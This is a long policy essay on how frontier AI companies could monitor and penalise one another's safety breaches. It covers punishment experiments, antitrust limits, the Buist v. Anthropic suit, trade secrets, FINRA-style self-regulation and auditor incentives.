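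Rewarding rivals with a share of the fines, as Törbel rewarded its official, would be risky. If Meta collected half of a $2 billion fine on OpenAI, it would have a $1 billion incentive to find a breach. The companies would do better to pay neutral inspectors a salary and send any fines to a public fund.

Ostrom's evidence comes from case studies, so it doesn't show how much each feature contributed. An important difference between these communities and AI companies is that a villager who ruined the pasture lost the use of it himself. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were instead protecting a reputation, which they could also improve through publicity.

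### Punishing people on doubtful evidence

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) tested what happens when members of a group can punish each other but can't be sure who deserves it. At the University of Bonn, 192 people, mostly students, played in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 units of money and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid 0.4 units to each of the four players, so for every unit contributed, the contributor lost 0.6 units but the group as a whole gained 0.6.

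The players then saw a figure for what each of the others had contributed. In some groups the figure was always correct, while in others it was correct 90% or 50% of the time and otherwise random. In most groups, players could then give up one unit to take three from another player. They had ten extra units a round to spend on this and kept whatever they didn't use.

| How often the figures were correct | Could players punish? | Average contribution per round | Average earnings per round |
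|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 35.5 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 35.3 |

(The figures of 35.5 and 35.3 follow from the other averages and the rules of the game. The fourth row uses data from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.)

Punishment raised contributions but cost money. With perfect information, the gain was slightly larger than the cost. When one figure in ten was wrong, the cost wiped out the gain. When half were wrong, players would have been better off without the power to punish.

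Players punished more when they were unsure, although Grechenig and colleagues had expected them to punish less. They used about 13% of their opportunities to punish when the figures were always right, and 25% when half were wrong. Generous players who were punished tended to contribute less in the next round.

Harsher punishment has limited benefits. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, had 339 students play a similar game for 50 rounds in groups of three. In half of the groups, a player who contributed had a 10% chance of appearing not to have contributed. Players in those groups earned an average of 22.0 points a round without punishment, 19.1 with ordinary punishment and 23.5 when each punishment did twice as much damage and had no upper limit. Severe punishment kept contributions high, but the damage it did offset most of the benefit. The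 difference between 19.1 and 23.5 was statistically significant, but the fall from 22.0 to 19.1 wasn't in a direct comparison of the groups. A moderate penalty may therefore be the worst choice, because it does harm without deterring much.

Punishment gives better results when it requires a majority vote. In a later experiment with 480 students, *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) compared groups whose members punished on their own with groups that needed a majority to punish. With the same 10% error rate, players earned 58.0 points a round under majority voting and 50.9 when they acted alone. They would have earned 50 if nobody had contributed or punished. Voting worked mainly because players who wanted revenge rarely found enough support. When one randomly chosen member decided for the whole group, earnings fell to 45.9, so the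 benefit came from requiring agreement rather than from acting together.

If the six signatories voted and the accused company abstained, a penalty would need the support of three of the other five. This would stop OpenAI from punishing Google on its own for commercial reasons. A vote wouldn't help if most companies broke the same rule, since they might all prefer to leave it unenforced.

In these games, students played for small sums and could not investigate a doubtful figure before punishing someone. A group of AI companies can check a member's internal records before acting on a failed safety test, so it could impose a large penalty with less risk of punishing a company that had complied.

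### What AI companies could withhold

A voluntary group's main power over a member is to withhold something the member needs. The group can't imprison anyone, and a company can refuse to pay a fine.

| What the group could withhold | Who would feel the loss most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about threats and flaws | Companies with small security teams | The offender's models become easier to misuse |
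| A safety certificate | Companies whose customers ask for one | It is worth little until customers do ask |
| Computing power and chips | Developers that rent data centres | Only a few members can impose it |
| Insurance | Companies that can't operate without cover | Rich companies can do without it unless a law requires it |

Withholding warnings is the easiest penalty to arrange but probably the least sensible. Members already share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, so they could simply leave a company out. But if the others know a prompt that gets xAI's model to help with a chemical weapon, keeping it from xAI would also put the public at risk. A large company would also find many of the flaws itself.

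Losing access to computing power would hurt a member much more. An AI developer that lost its data centres could not train new models or serve its customers. But Google and Amazon could cut off Anthropic's access, while Anthropic has no comparable power over them. Even Nvidia has limited power over Google, which has its own chips. A supplier that cut off a member would also lose a large customer, and a joint refusal to deal with a competitor could break competition law.

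A certificate is more promising because every member could lose it on the same terms. If a company earned $1 billion a year in profit from customers who insisted on a certificate, losing it for two years would cost $2 billion, about the penalty needed in the first example. Most customers do not insist on one now, so they would have to start before the penalty could be that large. Insurance would give the group similar power only if AI companies needed cover to operate, as reactor owners do.

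The companies could also put money at risk in advance. Each could deposit $2 billion with an independent trustee, who would give it to a public fund if the group confirmed a serious breach, so the offender couldn't refuse to pay. The deposit could earn interest for its owner, so an honest company would lose little. Smaller developers might not have $2 billion to deposit. An amount in proportion to revenue would suit them better, provided they also had less to gain from a breach.

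### Expulsion and the companies outside

Expulsion deters a company only if membership is worth more to it than the breach. Ambrus and Greiner cite a laboratory experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues in which groups that could vote to expel members cooperated more. But experimenters can make sure that expelled players end up worse off, which a group of AI companies can't do.

Suppose membership brings a company $300 million a year from customers who prefer certified models and costs it $100 million a year in extra tests and delays, for a net benefit of $200 million a year. If the company values a lasting income at ten times the annual amount, membership is worth $2 billion. A 25% chance of permanent expulsion would then just offset a $500 million gain from breaking the standard. If the company could rejoin after a year, expulsion would cost it only $200 million.

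Suppose competitors outside the group offer equally capable models at a lower price, and the benefit of membership falls by half. The company still pays $100 million a year for tests and delays but gets only $150 million in return. Membership is now worth $500 million, and a 25% chance of losing it deters breaches that earn up to $125 million. Halving the benefit cuts the deterrent by three quarters because the costs of membership stay the same, and an expelled company no longer pays them.

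Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers haven't signed the accord, but they can sell models without the group's permission and they benefit from some of its work. Nash's study of environmental codes in several industries noted that companies can get benefits such as a trade association's lobbying without joining. Barnett and King found that Responsible Care protected the share prices of non-members as much as those of members. If the accord reassures the public about AI in general, an expelled company would still benefit.

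Expelling a large member would also weaken the group. If the other five expelled Google, customers might conclude that the certificate no longer mattered, and Google could join Microsoft and Amazon in setting up a rival standard. Google's executives would know this when deciding whether to break the rules.

Expelling a company would end the other members' right to inspect it, even though an accident there could still hurt them. For most breaches, it would be better to suspend the company's certificate and vote until it fixes the problem, while still requiring it to admit reviewers. The company could still leave the group, so the certificate has to be valuable enough that the company wants it back.

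## Legal limits: competition law and trade secrets

Some of these penalties, and some of the monitoring that leads up to them, could break the law. In the United States, the main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". It is mostly used against competitors who agree to raise prices or produce less, but it could also apply to an agreement to improve products more slowly.

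### How monitoring can help a cartel

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic secretly agree to release a new model every nine months instead of every six. Each saves money on training, and customers keep paying the same price for older models. But any of them could win $500 million of business by releasing early, so each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating. Cartels often collapse for this reason. If the three could inspect one another's training schedules, they would detect cheating well before the release, and the deal might last for years.

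A safety scheme could require rivals to share schedules that would also help them avoid competing. To confirm a six-week delay by Anthropic, for example, OpenAI would have to see the original start date, the new one and the computing power set aside for the delayed work. OpenAI could then postpone its own next model without much fear of losing customers, even if nobody had asked it to. Competition authorities therefore worry when rivals exchange release dates, computing plans or details of unreleased products, whatever the stated purpose. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds that a company might infer such information just from having access to a rival's unreleased model.

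### Which acts are risky

American courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any harm. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason" and look at the actual effects. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved them. The court then weighs the remaining benefits against the harm.

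Safety may not count as a benefit in this weighing. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court answered that nobody can defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. An unnamed expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a reason agencies arguably can't trade competition for safety at all.

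AI companies would do better to argue that monitoring helps their customers. For example, a hospital that can compare properly tested models can make a better-informed purchase, which is good for competition. An agreement to hold back every new model does not help the hospital choose between models, even if it prevents a disaster.

The ratings below use distinctions from Felstead and from an October 2026 law-firm analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles. The ratings are rough because courts have little experience with such arrangements in AI.

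| What the companies do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a jailbreak | Low | The warning is technical and contains no business plans |
| Test a rival's released model | Low | The rival remains free to sell what it likes |
| Share reports of past incidents | Low to moderate | A report may describe an unreleased model |
| Agree on tests that every model must pass before release | Moderate | Customers may benefit, but the tests can delay releases or shut out small developers |
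| Inspect a rival's training plan | Moderate to high | The plan shows when the next model is coming |
| Agree to delay new models | Very high | A court may see a plain restriction of output |

Felstead examines delays more closely, using four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk of violating competition law. The risk is considerable if several companies sign a contract to pause together. In the third version, each company deals only with a shared auditor, but promises to pause if the auditor reports that another company's model has failed. An independent auditor and tests that leave no room for discretion would strengthen the companies' defence, though one company's failure would still delay the others' products. A pause that the law requires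 doesn't violate competition law.

Monitoring is legally safer when a failed test affects only the company that failed it. If Google's model fails a biosecurity test, the group can tell Google to fix the model before release, and Meta and OpenAI can keep competing in the meantime.

### When a penalty becomes a boycott

Competition law also limits what a group can do to a member or an outsider. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner complained that the American Gas Association had refused to give the burner its seal of approval. The maker alleged that the tests weren't objective, that its competitors had influenced them, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used the burner. The Supreme Court held that this conduct, if proved, would be illegal per se.

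The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), in which a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply dealer without a hearing. It ruled that expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something a company needs to compete.

A decision to suspend xAI's safety certificate would probably get the milder treatment for now, since few customers insist on one. But losing the certificate would cost a company $2 billion only if customers did insist on it, and the group would then control something every developer needed, which would make suspension legally riskier. Cutting off a company's chips and data centres by joint agreement would be riskier still, because it looks a lot like the gas companies' refusal to supply gas. Amazon would be much safer if it decided by itself which tests a model must pass before Amazon resells it.

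The group could lower the risk by publishing its criteria, giving the accused company a hearing, and letting it appeal to someone who doesn't compete with it. The group should also admit any developer that meets the standard. Hearings and appeals take time, so the group would need an emergency procedure for a model that is already doing damage.

### The argument over a waiver

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate limits on how fast they improve their models. He recognized the legal problem and, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, suggested that the government mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them. He also said the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety.

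OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a slower pace but said two days later that the company wouldn't wait for an exemption. OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, didn't think the three companies needed a waiver to talk about it, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Regulation can keep small competitors out, and an exemption can let large ones avoid competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, likewise objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

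Other officials thought existing law was good enough. Mondaq's analysis quotes Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, as saying that AI is not exempt from the laws "already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern.

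Kanter and Lehane are probably right about much of peer monitoring. Companies have shared warnings through the Frontier Model Forum since 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models without a waiver. But their argument doesn't cover an agreed slowdown, which was the main point of Amodei's essay. The law firm Vinson & Elkins makes the same distinction. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the firm considers joint testing and sharing information about threats lawful, but thinks the rule of reason is a weak defence for a pact to slow innovation.

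Ferguson's suspicion also applies more to some kinds of cooperation than others. An expensive set of compulsory tests designed by the six largest companies could easily keep other developers out of the market, while a scheme that warned every developer, including Cohere, about new jailbreaks wouldn't keep anyone out.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Three days after Ferguson spoke, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) in federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that *Buist v. Anthropic* makes a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models.

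The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the public replies as acceptance, and it contains no leaked emails. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. The complaint also mentions a working group of company representatives that has allegedly met regularly since July.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are using Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence. They argue that the request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. Other companies may decide that it's safer not to ask the government for permission, which would be unfortunate because companies setting up a cautious scheme would want permission first.

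*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to collective restraint, not to a company slowing down by its own choice. On that view, Anthropic could delay its own training as long as it liked.

The companies have some plausible defences. Agreeing with an essay isn't the same as promising to do what it proposes, and courts need more than similar behaviour by competitors to find an agreement. The law also generally protects people who ask the government for new rules. Damages may be hard to prove too, since the complaint concedes that any slowdown hasn't yet shown up in the companies' products.

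The plaintiffs call their loss a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose each subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that would have been worth $21 without the agreement. With ten million subscribers, the loss is $120 million a year. Courts triple damages in such cases, bringing the total to $360 million. Each defendant can be liable for the whole sum and has no right to make the others contribute. Competition law thus has its own form of joint liability, which discourages companies from working together.

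Even a small chance of losing such a case could outweigh the benefit of monitoring. A 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, which would cancel the $10 million that a company gained by monitoring a rival in the earlier example.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and take them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let the company separate from the suit. On 19 November, Legal 500 reported that the judge had yet to answer the main question. The court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

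All four defendants signed the White House accord 11 days after the suit began. Legal 500 notes that the government called on the companies to regulate themselves without giving them immunity. Trump's approval probably wouldn't protect them in court. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had propped up prices were not immune just because officials knew about the scheme and may have tacitly approved it.

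The suit could also make conditional promises riskier. Anthropic's safety framework commits it to match its competitors' risk reduction in some circumstances, and to delay its models until it can. Anthropic made that promise alone, but if OpenAI and Google published matching promises in reply, a plaintiff could describe the exchange as another offer and acceptance. Felstead sees a similar problem in OpenAI's charter, where OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that is close to building human-level AI. OpenAI can hardly assist a competitor without some sort of agreement, though it can stop competing by itself.

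### What guidance the companies have

The most useful official document is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement covers technical material, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, customers or strategic plans. A newly discovered jailbreak fits this description well. A reviewer's finding that Google skipped a biosecurity test fits less well, because it is information about Google's conduct and perhaps its schedule.

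Companies could also rely on the two agencies' 2000 general guidelines for collaboration between competitors until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines set out "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20% of a market, and for research projects that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier AI companies, but hoped that the two FTC members who had opposed the withdrawal, including Ferguson, would write new guidelines once they held the majority.

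By September 2026, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. In mid-November, the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still asking for guidance. Most of them opposed an exemption, and several wanted the agencies to answer companies' questions about specific plans. Companies would learn from guidance when the government intended to sue. It wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the four in *Buist*, although Mondaq's analysis notes that judges may find it persuasive.

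### Felstead's proposals

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would be lawful under the rule of reason, but that legal uncertainty deters companies. One proposal builds on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under this law, courts must apply the rule of reason to research joint ventures, and companies that notify the government of a venture can limit any damages to the actual loss. In the example above, that would cut damages from $360 million to $120 million.

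Companies could probably already rely on this law to design tests together. It doesn't cover agreements that restrict what a member sells, so Felstead suggests amending it to cover safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. The amendment would have to define narrowly what triggers a pause, or companies could call any convenient delay a safety pause.

A second proposal copies the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats from competition law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an equivalent for AI that would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead likes this draft, and it would help peer monitoring more than the first proposal because it would protect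 reviewers who report what they find. But almost anything, including a release date, might relate to a frontier model risk. The draft also wouldn't obviously protect a group that penalised a member.

Felstead's other proposals don't need Congress. The agencies could publish new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. A company could also ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a planned scheme. The department would reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that AI companies hadn't applied partly because they feared that the department would decline to say, or that applying would attract an investigation. Even a favourable reply states only the department's present intentions.

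For a modest scheme, a Justice Department business review looks like the best first step. The companies could describe who would see which information, and change the design if the department objected. Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president set up voluntary agreements with industry for national defence. Companies that carry out these agreements may have a defence against antitrust claims. That might also protect them in private lawsuits, which a letter from the Justice Department cannot do.

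### European law

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it can exempt those that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Felstead quotes a 2023 regulation that exempts some joint research because pooling complementary skills can bring better products to market sooner. Joint work on safety tests fits that reasoning better than an agreement to slow down development.

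Technical meetings between competitors can lead to breaches of competition law, as a case about diesel cars shows. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that cleans exhaust gases. In 2021, the European Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning the exhaust better than the law required, and it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies that agreed on a minimum safety standard would face less legal risk if each remained free to exceed it and to advertise doing so.

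### Keeping trade secrets

AI companies have their own reasons to hide their training methods from rivals. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that showed its methods to a competitor without a confidentiality agreement could lose that protection. Even with an agreement, the competitor's engineers would still remember what they had read, and three kinds of safeguard try to address this problem.

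Companies can separate reviewers from product work. An OpenAI engineer who had inspected Google might be barred from building OpenAI's models for a year. If six reviews a year each needed three engineers for a month, the companies would get 18 engineer-months of reviewing and lose up to 18 engineer-years of product work. Having six people do three reviews each would reduce that loss to about a third. The engineers could do safety research while barred from product work, but the best ones might refuse the job, and permanent reviewers would gradually lose the current knowledge that makes a competitor's engineers useful as reviewers.

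Companies can also limit what reviewers take away. Reviewers might read records only on the host's computers, make no copies, and let a lawyer remove release dates and technical details from their notes. These limits help prevent copying, but they leave reviewers with little proof if the host later denies a finding. To address this, the host could leave a sealed copy of the records with a trustee, who would open it only in a dispute. A lawyer who works for the host might also remove the finding itself, so an independent lawyer would be better.

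The strictest option is an intermediary that inspects every company and tells the others only whether each one passed. This gives the best protection against both leaks and collusion, because OpenAI, for example, would never see Google's records. A secret deal between competitors is still illegal if they make it through an intermediary. The drawback is that OpenAI couldn't tell whether Google passed narrowly or easily, or how many breaches the test misses. If the test misses most of them, a pass is weak evidence that Google follows the standard.

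The intermediary could publish more without revealing any company's plans. It could describe its test methods, report how often it caught planted faults, and list the records a company refused to show it. It could also employ engineers on leave from several AI companies, who would know where to look for a skipped test. But with an intermediary, the companies would learn much less from one another's mistakes, and learning from mistakes was the reason nuclear operators started visiting each other's plants.

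## Outside authority: regulators, auditors and self-regulatory bodies above the group

If an intermediary that inspects every AI company is accountable to those companies, they can cut its budget or tell it to stop asking about a test they would all like to skip. One accountable to a government can force a company to open its records, but it may struggle to hire people who understand them. Most current plans for AI are meant to combine industry expertise with outside authority, and they differ mainly in how much of that authority the government holds.

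### Why a self-regulator goes easy on its members

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation that polices fraud, such as a stock exchange that checks whether brokers cheat their customers. The organisation decides how often to investigate its members and how to punish those it catches, and the members then compete for customers. Because the organisation serves its members, it investigates less often than customers would want.

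Members can gain from weak enforcement even if none of them steals. Suppose an investment has earned $100, and a broker could keep the money by claiming that it earned nothing. If investigators would catch the lie 95% of the time and take the money back, lying is worth $5 on average, so a $5 fee is enough to keep the broker honest. If they would catch it only 80% of the time, the fee has to be $20. Customers would then avoid a broker who charged only $5, because they would expect that broker to steal. Weak enforcement therefore raises every broker's income, even though they compete.

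Suppose the government could raise the detection rate to 95% at a cost of $8 per investment. That would save each customer $15, so the government has a good reason to step in. But if the self-regulator raises its own rate to 87%, the fee falls to $13 and government enforcement would save only $8. That is no more than it costs, so the government has no reason to step in. DeMarzo and colleagues concluded more generally that the threat of government enforcement makes a self-regulator stricter, but only enough to keep the government out.

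A more efficient government makes the threat stronger. If it could do the job for $3, the self-regulator would have to catch 92% of lies. In AI, the federal body that tests models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Industry insiders doubt that it has the expertise or money to examine the most complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Better government testers could make an industry body stricter even if they rarely tested anything.

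The laboratory experiment in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* supported the model's predictions, including that government oversight can largely offset the members' market power even if it is less efficient than the self-regulator's own.

The model probably understates the problem for AI. A broker's customers can protect themselves by paying more for honesty, but most victims of an AI disaster would have no contract with the company that caused it. A self-regulator might also make customers less careful. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), the self-regulator's investigations partly replace the penalties that customers would otherwise impose by taking their business elsewhere, which can leave members better off and customers worse off. A hospital that saw a safety certificate might stop asking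 about a developer's record.

### How FINRA works

Several AI executives want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American brokerage firms. It has more than 3,000 members and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. As Thomas explains, a brokerage has to join before it can trade securities. FINRA examines its members and can fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them from the business. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

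The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry and has the final say over FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes go through public comment first and often take a few months.

This arrangement solves some problems that a voluntary group of AI companies would face. A brokerage can't escape a penalty by resigning and carrying on as before. Because the law provides for the system, competing firms can also follow common rules of conduct without much fear of an antitrust suit. But while brokers pay for the system and help govern it, FINRA's own examiners, rather than other brokers, inspect them.

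FINRA's record includes some serious failures. In 1994, two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. The dealers' self-regulator, which later became part of FINRA, had not stopped this. The SEC responded by requiring the self-regulator to have a more diverse board, with seats for the public.

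Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a FINRA member firm. When he confessed to fraud in December 2008, his customers believed they had about $65 billion in their accounts. FINRA oversaw the firm's brokerage business, but the fraud was in its investment-advice business, which the SEC was responsible for overseeing. The SEC had received detailed complaints for years but had not checked with outside parties whether Madoff's trades had taken place. Government supervision can fail too, particularly when two bodies divide the work and neither checks the basic facts.

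Thomas argues that a dozen AI companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. Having fewer companies to watch would help, but a skipped test could still be hard to find among one company's millions of records.

Critics also accuse FINRA of leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding fault, but it based its count on public records.

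### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that the industry provide most of the funding and that the board include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". At first, developers would volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever country it came from. The body would consult developers about its first tests but later write secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It might update the tests every quarter and could also coordinate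 a slowdown.

Under this plan, rivals would contribute expertise without inspecting each other. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which would have the power from the first day to block a model's release.

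The voluntary stage is the plan's weakest part. A developer that expected to fail could choose not to submit its model, and the other developers' results would then make the industry look safer than it was. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic case for starting this way but wanted a clear roadmap for making the rules compulsory. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, as saying that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard".

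Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, worry more about money and access. They compare industry funding to the system in which companies paid the agencies that rated their debt, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose funding the safety standards entirely from outside the industry. AI companies would fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. Companies would commit to several years of funding and model access in the same agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This condition is sensible because developers can usually decide at each release what outsiders may see.

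### The companies' own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). On 24 September, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

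The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about running it but had not decided whether it should test models itself. Nobody has explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules. No major news outlet had reported its launch by 5 December 2026.

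Some accounts of these plans suggest that developers might examine one another's systems. The closest source for this is a separate report by The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's commercial models. That deal would have involved only two companies, and there is no sign that the Standards Authority would organise anything similar. It could certify the auditors of all three companies without any company seeing a rival's records.

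The authority would also start with only half of the White House accord's six signatories. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised Trump against a standards body in a phone call, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, and Meta thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. The authority couldn't make Meta join. DeMarzo and colleagues' model suggests that it would also be lenient with its own members unless they feared something worse. Bipartisan bills in Congress pose such a threat, because they would require independent audits and tests before release. But the companies can reasonably doubt the threat for now, since none of the bills had become law by late November, according to Tam, in *United States*.

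### Thomas's supervised version

Thomas proposes that Congress create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or revenue, to join a self-regulator. The agency would designate the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulator. The Forum already brings many of the companies together to share warnings.

Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Engineers on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules. If a model scored above a danger threshold and the company released it without completing the required safety tests, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself, provided Congress gave it that power. The agency would also have the final say over the Forum's rules and penalties, partly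 because the US Constitution limits how much power Congress can hand to a private body.

The board could become too large. If twelve companies each had a seat, independent directors would need at least 13 seats for a majority, making a board of at least 25. With six companies, seven independents would be enough. The independents would also need their own technical staff, or they might have to rely on the companies to tell them whether a rule was too strict.

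Rivals would have more influence under Thomas's plan than under a government agency, but less than in the Standards Authority. The plan could include peer review, since engineers who help write the audit rules could also join inspections. Its disadvantage is that Congress has to pass it.

### Auditors that the audited company chooses

The White House accord relies on outside auditors instead, and each signatory has to hire one by 31 December. An auditor doesn't compete with the company, but it may want to be rehired. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this matters.

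Many industrial plants in Gujarat must have an annual pollution audit, and under the normal system each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly moved about half to a new system, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

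Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came largely from their incentives rather than from which firms took part.

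The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but useful improvement. The auditors couldn't order these cuts themselves, but they sent their reports to a state regulator that could shut a plant down. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most.

An AI auditor could face the same temptation. Suppose an evaluation firm makes $5 million a year in profit from Google and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. If reporting a serious fault makes Google 40 percentage points more likely to drop the firm, reporting it costs the firm $20 million in expected profit. If a second team would discover a hidden fault 20% of the time, the fine for hiding one has to exceed $100 million to deter the firm, and a fine that large would bankrupt most evaluation firms. If a central fund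 paid the firm and chose its clients at random, reporting a fault would cost it almost nothing, and a much smaller fine would be enough.

AI audits are harder to check than audits of smoke emissions. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Repeat checks would work best on factual questions, such as whether the company ran a test on the date it gave and recorded the result correctly.

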